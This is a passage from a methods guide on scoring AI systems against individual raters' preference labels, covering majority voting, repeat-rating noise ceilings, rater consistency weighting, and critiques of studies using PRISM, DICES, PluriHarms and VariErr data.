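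These figures depend on how the panel's labels are combined. Resnick and colleagues use a method that learns from other items how the next rater tends to respond after a given set of votes. When they instead used the raw vote shares as probabilities, the Reddit result rose from 2.39 to 11.41 because the panel's predictions got worse, even though the upvotes were no more informative than before. A high rater equivalence is therefore less trustworthy if the panel's votes were combined crudely.

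### When a majority label is the right tool

Voting works well when there is one true answer, raters find it more often than not, and they make different mistakes. If a misleading sentence fools most raters in the same way, more votes won't help. Kraus and Kroll describe an alternative to voting for projects that need a single reference answer. Raters discuss each disagreement, or an additional rater settles it.

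Resnick and colleagues recommend using the truth instead of a vote where the truth can be checked. For example, a biopsy is a better standard for a tumour classifier than a majority vote of radiologists. They show that without such a check, no fixed panel size guarantees the right score, and a panel of three can rank two classifiers wrongly when a single rater would rank them correctly.

A majority label is also reasonable when one decision has to apply to everyone and the aim is to satisfy as many people as possible. If a company can offer only one default reply to each prompt in the table, the majority's choice is its best option. The company should still test that default against each person's labels, because it would score 100% against the majority labels, which would hide the 30%.

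Majority labels may be good enough for ranking a few systems whose scores are far apart. When Jha ranked six models by the experts' majority labels and then by the crowdworkers', the order was the same. This was partly luck, because two models were only 0.8 percentage points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range, changing the raters would alter the ranking 86% of the time. Any two models within about 4.3 points of each other have at least a 5% chance of swapping places, so an evaluator should check the gaps before relying on the order.

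## Collecting each person's judgments and measuring their stability

To score a system person by person, an evaluator needs many labels from each person and an estimate of how often that person would give the same label again. The major public preference datasets mostly keep one label per item, so evaluators will often have to collect their own data.

### The procedure in order

The evaluator should begin by recruiting the people whose judgment is the standard. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people like answers that draw on an assistant's memory of them. Participants extracted a profile and recent queries from their own ChatGPT accounts, then compared answers to those queries. This was expensive, because each person was paid $14 an hour for a half-hour task that yielded about nine usable comparisons after quality checks.

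To build a benchmark of how people want robots to behave, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026, *RobotEQ 3.0*) recruited 20 people and kept the ten whose questionnaire answers diverged most. Choosing people who differ this much helps to show whether a system can tell people apart, but an average over those ten doesn't estimate how well the system would serve users in general.

Everyone should then judge some of the same items. This overlap lets the evaluator find each person's deviation items, on which that person's label differs from the majority label. It also makes it easier to check later whether a system's predictions for one person would fit anyone else just as well. The drawback is that the shared items can't all be questions the person really asked.

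In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 exchanges from a dataset in which users had rated answers to their own prompts, and had about nine new people rate each one. The strangers' average text ratings differed from the original users' by only 0.41 points on a 100-point scale. Strangers can therefore match the general level of users' ratings, but the averages don't show that they would pick the same response as a particular user. A sensible compromise is to use a large shared set of requests plus a smaller set of each person's own.

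Raters also need a neutral option. In the memory study, people chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 usable judgments (18%). Without that option, they would have had to pick a side, and might well have picked the other side on another day. People seem to use the option sensibly. When Broukhim and colleagues' text raters declared a tie, they had rated the two responses 3.3 points apart on average, compared with 41.7 when they named a winner. Ties don't count towards accuracy on two-way choices, so allowing them means collecting more comparisons. At the memory study's rate, getting 240 two-way choices would take about 293 comparisons.

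The evaluator should randomize the order of the responses and record it. When Broukhim and colleagues showed responses one after the other, people rated the second more favourably. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people compared four models side by side, and the model in the last position came first in 28.6% of rankings instead of the expected 25%. Randomizing takes little effort and stops position from favouring one system on average. An individual's labels can still reflect a preference for a position, so it's better to balance the order across the items each person sees. The recorded order also lets the evaluator check whether someone is choosing by position.

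Written reasons can help the evaluator tell a misreading from a difference in taste. If they are optional, many people will skip them. The memory study allowed notes, but neither of its two published example judgments included one. Requiring a reason every time would slow everyone down, so the evaluator could require one on a random fifth of the items, after the person has chosen. Even then, the reason people give may not be what decided their choice.

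Finally, each person should judge some items again several days later, with the responses in the opposite order. Reversing the order means that someone who always clicks on the left will pick a different response the second time, instead of looking perfectly consistent. The repeats let researchers estimate how much of a system's measured error comes from the person's own inconsistency. But people have to come back, and repeated items take time that could go to new ones.

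*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used reversed repeats when asking people how similar two texts were. On three questions with 24 repeats each, people gave the same score 16, 18 and 19 times, and no score changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. This shows that the method is workable, but preferences may be less steady than judgments of similarity.

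### How many items each person must judge

Person-level accuracy is the share of one person's own labels that a system predicts correctly. If the true accuracy is p and the person has judged n separate items, the 95% interval extends about this far on either side of the measured score:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 60 items and accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 12.7 percentage points, so a measured score of 55% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 42% to 68%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items, or 240.

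The table also gives a rough cost, based on the 79 seconds Broukhim and colleagues' text raters took per comparison and their pay of $12 an hour.

| Items judged by one person | Margin at 50% accuracy | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 26 minutes | $5 |
| 60 | ±13 points | 1.3 hours | $16 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 2.2 hours | $26 |
| 240 | ±6 points | 5.3 hours | $63 |
| 960 | ±3 points | 21 hours | $253 |

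Broukhim and colleagues found that ratings stayed stable over 20 comparisons even as people sped up. They suggest that sessions of up to an hour are workable, which would mean six sessions for 240 items. Nobody in their study worked for that long, so an evaluator should check whether people judge as carefully in the later sessions as in the earlier ones.

Comparing two systems on the same person's items is also imprecise. Suppose the systems make different predictions on 12 of 60 pairs, and the first is right on nine of those and the second on three. The first leads by 10 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 11 points, so the two could be equally good.

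### Why more raters per item don't help

Evaluators often try to improve a dataset by getting more people to judge each item. This makes each item's average more reliable, but it gives no more evidence about any one person's judgments.

Broukhim and colleagues measured how reliability grows with the number of raters. They used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if ratings vary only because the responses differ and close to 0 if a rating depends almost entirely on other things, such as who gave it. The reliability of an average over k raters follows from the reliability of one rater, R:

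kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

| | One rater | Four raters | About nine raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Audio | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

By one convention, reliability below 0.5 is poor and 0.75 or above is good. The gain in reliability from each additional rater shrinks quickly, and raising the reliability of the text ratings to 0.9 would take an estimated 29 raters.

Each participant judged only 20 items, so the margin of error on any one person's accuracy would be 22 points. Recruiting another hundred people to judge those items would not reduce it. The intraclass correlation also counts both lasting differences in taste and careless clicks as unreliability. An evaluator with money for 2,400 labels could have ten people judge 240 items each, or 120 people judge 20 each. The first plan would measure each person's judgments much more precisely, while the second would cover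 a wider range of people.

### What three public datasets allow

PRISM, DICES and PluriHarms all keep individual ratings, but their designs suit different questions.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people hold live conversations with language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, rated the first replies of up to four models on a 100-point scale with the numbers hidden, and then continued with the model they had rated highest.

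*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains people's judgments of the safety of conversations in which someone else had tried to provoke a chatbot. In the smaller of its two parts, every rater judged all 350 conversations, while in the larger, each rater judged only some of the 990.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. It used prompts instead of responses partly to collect more ratings per person.

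| Dataset | People | Items per person | Same items for everyone | Judged answers to own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | About 46 responses, in five or six conversations | No | Yes |
| DICES-350 | 123, of whom 104 kept | 350 conversations | Yes | No |
| DICES-990 | 173, of whom 160 kept | Roughly 340 to 400 conversations | Partly | No |
| PluriHarms | 100 | 150 prompts | Yes | No (they rated the prompts) |

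PRISM comes closest to measuring what users want from an assistant. But if one person rates blunt answers highly and another doesn't, they may have different tastes or may have asked about different things. The 46 ratings also contain less information than 46 separate items would, because ratings from one conversation share a topic and often a model. The margin of error for one person is therefore wider than the 14 points the formula gives.

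DICES-350 has enough items to reduce the margin to about 5 points, and PluriHarms to about 8 if its ratings are converted to binary labels. In both datasets, every rater rated every item, so an evaluator can look for people who consistently depart from the majority. However, the labels are about safety and harm. Someone may find a question about self-harm worrying and still want the assistant to answer it fully, so predicting these labels well doesn't show that a system can predict which replies the person prefers.

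DICES-350, PluriHarms and PRISM lack the repeated ratings needed to measure how stable a person's judgments are. After filtering, DICES-350 has 36,400 rows, exactly one for each pairing of 104 people with 350 conversations. PluriHarms has 15,000 ratings, one for each pairing of 100 people with 150 prompts. PRISM records one score for each response as it appears.

PRISM-X brought back 530 of PRISM's participants two years later, but they held new conversations. Kirk and colleagues measured self-consistency by comparing each person's ratings of four models with their ranking of those models in the same trial. The top choice matched 68.8% of the time. This comparison shows how much an answer depends on how the question is asked, but not whether people would give the same answer a week later.

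### What happened when people judged again

In the memory study's repeat test, ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs of responses to the same queries, without seeing their first choices. The researchers counted how often each person preferred the same response both times, even if the strength of the preference had changed.

| First preference | Same response preferred again | Share |
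|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

This is a lot of change for three days, especially as these people were judging answers to their own questions. But the sample is small. The 95% interval for the overall figure runs from about 57% to 79%, and it should be wider because the 75 comparisons come from only ten people. The slight preferences could even have been random, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. The researchers don't report reversing the order of the responses, so some of the agreement may come from people favouring the same side of the screen twice.

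Testing the model only on strong preferences left 291 of the 673 two-way choices. This made the test cleaner, but the measured accuracy doesn't apply to the closer choices, which people made more often.

*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) proposes repeating annotation tasks at intervals and correlating the pooled scores. Comparing only pooled scores can miss changes in each person's judgments. If one person switches from A to B and another from B to A, the pooled score doesn't change.

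### The noise ceiling

Occasion noise is the variation in a person's labels when they judge the same item more than once. It limits how well any system can score, because a system can't predict these changes.

As in Gordon and colleagues' model, suppose a person departs from their usual choice with probability e each time, independently. Two answers agree if both are the usual choice or neither is:

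repeat agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving this for e gives:

e = (1 − √(2 × repeat agreement − 1)) / 2

For the overall agreement of 68%, the square root is √0.36 = 0.6, so e is 20%. A system that always predicted each person's usual choice would match a single recorded answer 80% of the time. This is the noise ceiling, the highest expected score for any system given how often people contradict themselves.

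| First preference | Repeat agreement | e | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 58.6% | 29% | 71% |
| Strong | 73.9% | 15% | 85% |
| All | 68.0% | 20% | 80% |

The ceiling is higher than the repeat agreement because both of the person's answers can vary, while a system's prediction can stay fixed. The memory researchers' model reaches 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences, about 12 points below a ceiling of about 85%. The researchers instead describe that accuracy as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9%, which makes the remaining room for improvement seem small.

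The small sample also makes the ceiling uncertain, since agreement between 57% and 79% gives a ceiling anywhere from 69% to 88%. Estimating a separate ceiling for each person is harder still. With 20 repeats and agreement near 68%, the margin of error on one person's agreement is about 20 points, and reducing it to 10 would take 84 repeats. Most evaluators will have to pool repeats across people, which hides differences in how steady each person is.

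An evaluator can raise the ceiling by asking the same question several times and using the person's most common answer. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of differing from the person's usual choice, the majority of three matches that choice 89.6% of the time. But at three judgments per item, a person willing to make 240 judgments could label only 80 items, which widens the margin of error on a score near 50% from 6 percentage points to 11.

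### When the ceiling is wrong

The formula assumes that e is the same for every item. In practice, people are probably firm about some choices and indifferent about others. In the most extreme case, a person would always repeat the same answer on 36% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. Repeat agreement would still be 68%, but the best possible score would also be 68%, because no system can predict a coin toss. If e varies, the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the best possible score.

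The ceiling calculation also assumes only two possible answers. People in the repeat test could choose "about the same", and the researchers don't report how many of the 24 changed answers were ties rather than reversals. If half were ties and the evaluator dropped them, agreement would be 51 of 63, or 81%, and the ceiling would rise to 89%. Researchers who publish repeat tests should report ties separately.

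People look more consistent than they are when they remember their first answers. Suppose they remembered and repeated their first choice on a quarter of the pairs. Agreement on the other pairs would then be only 57% if overall agreement were 68%, which gives an e of 31% and a ceiling of 69% instead of 80%. A longer gap between sessions reduces this problem.

A longer gap also gives people more time to change their minds, which makes them look less consistent than they are. Suppose a person's usual choice really changed on 10% of the pairs between sessions. Then e would be about 16%, and the ceiling for answers from a single session would be about 84%. The evaluator shouldn't treat such changes as noise, because a good system should adapt to them.

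Some preferences seem to last much longer than three days. When Kirk and colleagues showed PRISM participants their own statements from two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92.0% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. But it's easy to agree with your own words when you see them again, and 46.8% made edits when given the chance. People whose general preferences last can also still waver over particular answers.

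If people can't return, a weaker check is possible in a single session. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes testing whether a person's comparisons are consistent with each other. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. This test takes three comparisons and no repeats. Under the same simple model of noise, the chance of a contradictory set of three is e(1 − e), which is 16% when e is 20%. Someone clicking at random would produce contradictions only 25% of the time, so it takes many sets to distinguish random clicking from an inconsistent person's judgments. The test also misses people who are consistent today but would choose differently next week.

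### Weighting people by their consistency

Some evaluators use repeats to decide how much each person should count. In RobotEQ 3.0, ten people each looked at 1,800 scenes and selected one or more of five actions that a robot might take. Twenty scenes appeared twice without being marked as repeats. Zhang and colleagues set each person's weight to the share of decisions to select or leave out an action that stayed the same. If w is a person's weight and M is the system's score for that person, the overall score is:

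Σ(w × M) / Σw

The weights are meant to reduce the influence of careless labels, and they don't change the scores for individuals. But they can raise the overall score when a system does poorly for someone whose judgments are inconsistent. Suppose a system scores 80% for each of nine people with weights of 0.9 and 40% for a tenth with a weight of 0.6. The plain average is 76%, and the weighted average is 77.2%.

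The method gives less weight to people who were tired or careless, but also to people who were torn between good options or changed their minds. A person's weight also depends on how many actions they select. Someone who picks one of the five actions at random would keep 68% of their decisions unchanged on average, while someone who picks two at random would keep only 52%. Participants selected 2.24 actions on average, so a low weight may partly reflect that a person was willing to accept several actions.

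It's fairer to give everyone equal weight and report each person's score next to an estimate of their own noise ceiling. A system that scores 60% for someone whose ceiling is 65% has learned most of what it can about that person. If the ceiling is 90%, the same score leaves a large gap, and the evaluator should find out why.

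## Telling differences in values from errors and misreadings

Having people judge the same items more than once can show how much of the disagreement between them reflects their lasting views. But people can disagree consistently because they interpreted the question differently, so the evaluator has to find out what each person thought they were judging.

### The four parts of a rating

Suppose people score responses from 0 to 100. An evaluator can treat each score as the sum of four parts:

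rating = item average + leniency + stable view of the item + occasion noise

The item average is the mean score that raters give the response. Leniency is how far a rater's scores usually fall above or below other raters' scores. The stable view is the rater's lasting reaction to this response, after allowing for leniency. Occasion noise is whatever remains of the score.

Suppose a response averages 60 and Ana usually scores 5 points higher than other people. We would expect her to give it 65, but she gives it 45. The 20-point gap could be a lasting dislike of the response, a passing bad mood, or a lasting dislike worth 30 points partly offset by a good mood worth 10. We can't separate her stable view from the noise with a single rating, because any two numbers that add up to −20 explain the gap equally well. Adding raters wouldn't help. Having Ana rate more items would give a better estimate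 of her leniency, but her stable view of each new item would also be unknown.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians judged whether AI responses to health questions met set criteria. The choice of criterion explained only about 4% of the variance in whether they disagreed. The remaining 96% could include differences between cases, differences in clinical judgment and simple mistakes.

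A second rating of the same item makes the split possible. When we subtract one of Ana's ratings from the other, the first three parts cancel and only noise remains. If the noise is independent on the two occasions and equally large, then:

average of (first rating − second rating)² = 2 × noise variance

A mean squared difference of 200 between repeats therefore gives a noise variance of 100, or a typical error of 10 points. Suppose the ratings from one occasion have a variance of 250 after we remove item averages and leniency. This variance comes from both stable views and noise, so stable views account for 250 − 100 = 150, or 60% of it.

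### How much was stable in a large survey

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, applied this kind of model to Twin-2K-500, a survey of 2,058 people that repeated some questions after a median of about four weeks. They analysed 49 questions with ordered answer scales. Once they had removed each question's average, the remaining variance divided as follows:

| Part | Share of variance |
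|---|---|
| Stable view of the particular question | 54.8% |
| Stable tendency to answer higher or lower in general | 6.4% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

If we leave out the general tendency, as in the worked example, the stable share is about 59%.

The researchers then tested how much of this a language model could predict. They gave GPT-4.1-mini a description of each person that drew on their answers to other questions. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only about 10% of people's stable views of particular questions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%, and would have recovered more if they weren't also noisy. So human inconsistency explains only part of the model's failure.

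The model did much better when the description was probably relevant. On ten questions about support for policies, it recovered stable views that accounted for 13.4% of the variance, compared with 0.4% on 29 other questions. Stable views accounted for about as much of the variance in both sets. Fine-tuning the model (training it further) on other people's answers reduced recovery from 5.7% of the variance to 0.5%.

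An ordinary accuracy score would have hidden most of this. Predicting each question's average answer for everybody scored 75.6 out of 100, while the model scored 72.7. Yet the model's predictions contained some information about individuals. In a related dataset, a stronger model's predictions explained 4.4% of the variance, but almost none after Ahn and colleagues reassigned each person's predictions to someone else.

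These figures come from survey questions, so the stable share may differ for judgments of AI responses. Repeat agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was only 68%.

### Do raters have preferences at all?

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels in preference datasets don't express a preference. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly from one survey to the next. Many respondents seemed to have no settled opinion but answered anyway.

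The paper sorts responses into four types. Its examples come from 44 cases in PRISM, the dataset of live conversations. In each case, one person scored identical replies to identical prompts at least 15 points apart.

| Type | What it is | One person's scores for the same reply | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but the task demands an answer | A greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
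| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater is confused or not reading | A reply that merely repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, which may not be fully settled | A reply agreeing with the user's view of people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

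Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks to tell these types apart:

- Time: does the person give the same item a similar rating later? If not, they may have no attitude.
- Wording: do two phrasings of the same request get similar ratings? If not, the person may be constructing a preference from the wording.
- Order: does the preference survive when the responses swap places? If not, the person may be clicking without much thought.
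- Related items: does the person take a consistent position across items that involve the same value? If not, they may have no coherent view, or a real one that hasn't settled.

The same person's scores for similar items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%), where people rated how harmful prompts were. The median of the raters' individual rates was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

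Three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms made the same request in different words, yet a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In four other pairs of similar prompts, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, but people rated the other as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of cases.

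The more consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The paper reports that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts.

### How far the evidence goes

The striking cases are real, but the totals are less reliable. The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the 44 cases, which the researchers selected because the scores were inconsistent, but under 4% of the 683 similar pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. The classification also depends on their view of which content could support a preference. They judged that greetings couldn't, so it's no surprise that they classified every inconsistent rating of generic content as a non-attitude.

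Some of the 44 repeats may not be separated in time. One of the prompts was "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which people are unlikely to type word for word in two conversations. Its two scores may belong to identical replies that appeared in the same conversation.

The counts of inconsistent pairs include differences that could be reasonable. Only 65 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. An appendix gives a much higher PRISM rate, 54.9%, but this covers 43,933 pairs, far more than people would produce by repeating themselves, so it probably includes ratings of different replies to the same prompt. The median rater's figure, 56.4%, is similar and may have the same problem. In PluriHarms, about 106 of the differences came from people who correctly scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, and the paper's detailed analysis classes those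 ratings as consistent.

More seriously, the 18.6% figure doesn't come from repeated ratings. For each person and theme, such as self-harm, the researchers divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who gives every self-harm prompt 100 but varies elsewhere gets a ratio of 0, which counts as perfect consistency. Someone who scores five self-harm prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 according to how dangerous they are can look no better than random, even if they would give the same scores next year. The division corrects for people who use a narrow range everywhere, but not for people who stay at one end of the scale within a theme. This may partly explain why "consistent" raters gave higher harm scores.

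The number of reversed labels is also doubtful. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, rather than from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which suggests that the published figure combines both filters. Dropping a random half of the raters would probably reverse some close verdicts too. A reversal also doesn't show that the new label is better, and the paper leaves open whether filtering improves reward models.

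### The replies to critics

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different types of inconsistency need different treatment, because a non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference is informative as long as the wording stays fixed. This is a good answer to the objection that developers could account for inconsistency with a richer noise model that has separate parameters for each rater and item. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency pushes harm ratings in one direction, but that claim relies on the flawed ratio.

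Averaging over many raters may not remove systematic errors. With the reactor prompts, for example, the average harm score was 14.9 points lower for the second wording. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a shift that large could also mean that many people saw a real difference between the requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues say that raters' inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention doesn't fully explain them. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so an evaluator can't easily screen for it in advance.

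They answer the objection that such checks cost too much by arguing that a few repeats are enough to be useful. Repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They accept that human feedback might become less important as developers train more on tasks with checkable answers, but note that safety, personalization and evaluation still depend on it. They also concede that only larger studies can show how common these problems are and how much they affect finished models.

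### Steady answers to different questions

Two raters can disagree consistently because they interpret a word differently, even if their values don't differ. Suppose a user writes that her father has just died and asks what to do next. One response lists the legal steps, and the other offers comfort and suggests calling a friend. The raters judge which is more "helpful". One takes the word to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive, and both would give the same answer every week for a year. In the four-part model, their disagreement is entirely stable. But they might agree about which response is more informative, which is more supportive, and which they would rather receive.

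When raters disagree because they value different things, a developer should personalize the system, but when they have only read a word differently, the evaluator should fix the question. Ghafouri and colleagues stress that none of their four checks can distinguish these two cases.

Evaluations often leave room for people to interpret criteria differently. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" to define helpfulness and harmfulness. Supplying several criteria doesn't necessarily prevent misreadings. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbots confused correctness with depth, and relevance with agreement.

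### Reasons and second thoughts

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for separating errors from valid variation. Four raters labelled 500 pairs of statements by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for every label. At least a month later, each rater saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason.

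In one pair, the first statement was that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that preprints could cost as much as $5. Two raters answered "neither" because the text gave no maximum price, and everyone later accepted their reasons. The rater who answered "contradiction" withdrew that answer in the second round, although two others accepted it. The rater who answered "implied" also withdrew that answer.

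Overall, raters still accepted 89% of their own labels and reasons. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 = chance, 1 = perfect), rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only labels that the raters who gave them still accepted. It rose to 0.69 when they instead kept only labels that at least two of the other three raters accepted.

For preferences, the method that gave the lower figure is better. Asking whether other people accept a reason is another form of majority vote, and it could remove a sincere label from someone with unusual tastes. Letting people withdraw their own labels avoids this, though another rater's argument may change someone's mind rather than reveal a mistake. The method is also slow, as each rater spent about 41 hours on 500 items, or five minutes per item, so an evaluator might use it only for contested items.

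The reasons people give can also show that they are using different standards. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared stories, and the paper's selected comments show that they disagreed because they judged the stories through different "evaluative lenses".

### Group comparisons and interviews

Psychologists use tests of differential item functioning to find questions that work differently across groups. The evaluator compares people from two groups who give similar ratings overall and looks for items on which they still differ. If both groups average 60 across all responses, but one rates the comforting reply to the bereaved user 75 and the other rates it 45, that item is worth checking.

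*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a related method to LLM judges. It adds a term for each rater-item pair that is positive when the rater is more severe on that item than their general severity predicts. The largest disagreements between models and people suggested that the models applied the severe items in a hate speech rubric more literally than people did, but applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly.

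Such tests show where ratings diverge but not why. They can also miss a difference that affects every item equally, because it looks like a general difference in severity.

Interviews can help find out why raters disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria. The interviewer should ask what a rater thought the user wanted and what "helpful" meant before asking whether the disagreement was a matter of opinion. *MEDAL* (2025) interviewed several raters and attributed all the disagreements to personal opinion. That may be right, but raters who clicked the wrong button may still defend the label when asked about it later.

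### Does a task have one truth or one per person?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the second-round judgments from VariErr to test whether a task behaves as if each item had one true label or each person had their own. They modelled the odds that a judge accepts another rater's label:

log-odds of acceptance = constant + item + rater + judge + pairing of rater and judge

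The model estimates how much each term varies. If there is one shared truth, acceptance should depend mostly on the item, because hard items confuse everybody. If each person has their own truth, acceptance should depend mostly on who gave the label and on whether that rater and the judge tend to agree.

| Source | Variance | Share of these four |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
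| Pairing of rater and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| Rater | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but their numbers support a weaker conclusion. Their own criterion requires the variances for raters and pairings to be much larger than the variance for items, but together they are only about a quarter as large. Judges account for the largest share of this combined variance, and a judge who rejects more labels may just be stricter. In four of the 16 pairings, people judged their own labels, so some of the variance may come from people favouring their own work.

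A second analysis counted an error whenever raters later rejected their own label. The error rate varied greatly between people but hardly at all between items. This fits the idea that the correct answer differs from person to person, but it would also happen if some people were more self-critical or more careless than others.

Chew and colleagues accept that consistent alignment between certain raters wouldn't prove that several answers are valid. The raters may share a bad shortcut or have a similar level of expertise. The study also had only four raters and one task. The test would be more informative on preference data with dozens of raters, where an evaluator could see whether the pairings matter more than they did in this study.

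### Using groups to find careless labels

If raters judged each item only once, an evaluator can look for help in what is known about their backgrounds. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, present a statistical model that tries to remove careless labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. It works as follows:

1. Each item has one true label for each group. Before seeing any data, the model treats all possible labels as equally likely.
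2. Each rater has a competence, which is the probability that they answer an item carefully.
3. A careful rater always gives their group's true label. A careless rater picks labels at random, according to personal habits that don't depend on the item.
4. The model finds the competences and habits that best explain all the observed labels, and estimates each group's true labels along with them.

Suppose seven of eight younger raters call an email polite, while all four older raters call it rude. A majority vote gives "polite" and treats the older raters as wrong. NUTMEG can infer "polite" for younger people and "rude" for older people. It estimates whether the eighth younger rater made a mistake based partly on how often that person disagrees with other younger raters on other items.

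Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 raters, 500 items and five labels per item. A fifth of the raters belonged to a minority group. As the groups disagreed on more items, older methods became worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. Its estimates of the raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one correct answer per item for everyone. Raising the rate of careless answers from 0 to 25% reduced accuracy for the minority by about 4% on average.

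Small groups remain difficult. With five labels per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of items have no minority rater (0.8⁵ = 33%). NUTMEG reached 92% accuracy with five labels per item when the minority made up 30% of raters, but would have needed more than 15 when it made up 10%.

On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted groups' judgments of politeness better than models trained on majority or unfiltered labels. The models did not differ significantly in predicting judgments of offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that opinions about offensiveness didn't divide by group. For instance, some people found an encouraging comment offensive because it contained vulgar language.

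The model's main weakness for person-level evaluation is that someone who sincerely differs from their group looks careless. Person 5 in the earlier table of ten preference pairs agreed with the majority on only three, but would have made the same choices again. If all five people belonged to one group, NUTMEG would probably give person 5 a low competence and largely ignore their labels. The simulations can't reveal this problem, because every simulated rater who answered carefully agreed with their group. An evaluator should therefore check whether a person also contradicts themselves before discarding their labels for low competence.

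### A procedure for a single disagreement

Suppose two people choose different responses to the same prompt. The evaluator can investigate in this order:

1. Check whether the question has a correct answer. If the raters disagree about whether a sum is right, work it out and correct the label.
2. Ask both people again several days later, with the responses in the opposite order. It's a mistake to ask only the person in the minority, because some minority labels would then switch to the majority by chance while the majority's own slips stayed in the data. Don't ask for reasons yet, since explaining a choice makes it easier to remember. If someone's answer changes, ask a third time and record the preference as weak.
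3. If both answers hold, ask what each person thought the user wanted and what they took the question to mean. If they were answering different questions, rewrite the item and collect new labels from everyone.
4. Ask each person for a reason, then show them the other person's reason without a name. Change a label only if the person who gave it withdraws it.
5. If both people read the question the same way and still stand by their answers, keep both labels as a difference in what they want. Score the system against each person's own label.
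6. If people can't return, keep their labels but allow for noise. Ana's score of 45 was 20 points below what we expected from her. If 60% of such variance is stable, the best estimate of her lasting view is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points below, so we should expect her to give the response about 53 next time.

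## Agreement measures for a person, a group and a distribution

After deciding which labels to keep, an evaluator has to choose how to compare a system's predictions with them. The choice matters because a system can match the distribution of opinions in a population and still predict most individuals' opinions incorrectly.

### Measures for one person

For a person who chooses between labels, the simplest measure is person-level accuracy, the share of their labels that the system predicts correctly. In the earlier table of five people and ten preference pairs, the system that predicts the majority label for everyone scores 90% for each of persons 1 to 4 and 30% for person 5.

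Accuracy can mislead when a person rarely uses one of the labels. Suppose someone finds 5 of 100 comments offensive. A filter that never flags anything is right about 95 comments but is useless to this person. A second filter flags 5 comments, and the person finds only one of those offensive. It is right about 92 comments, so its accuracy is lower than the first filter's.

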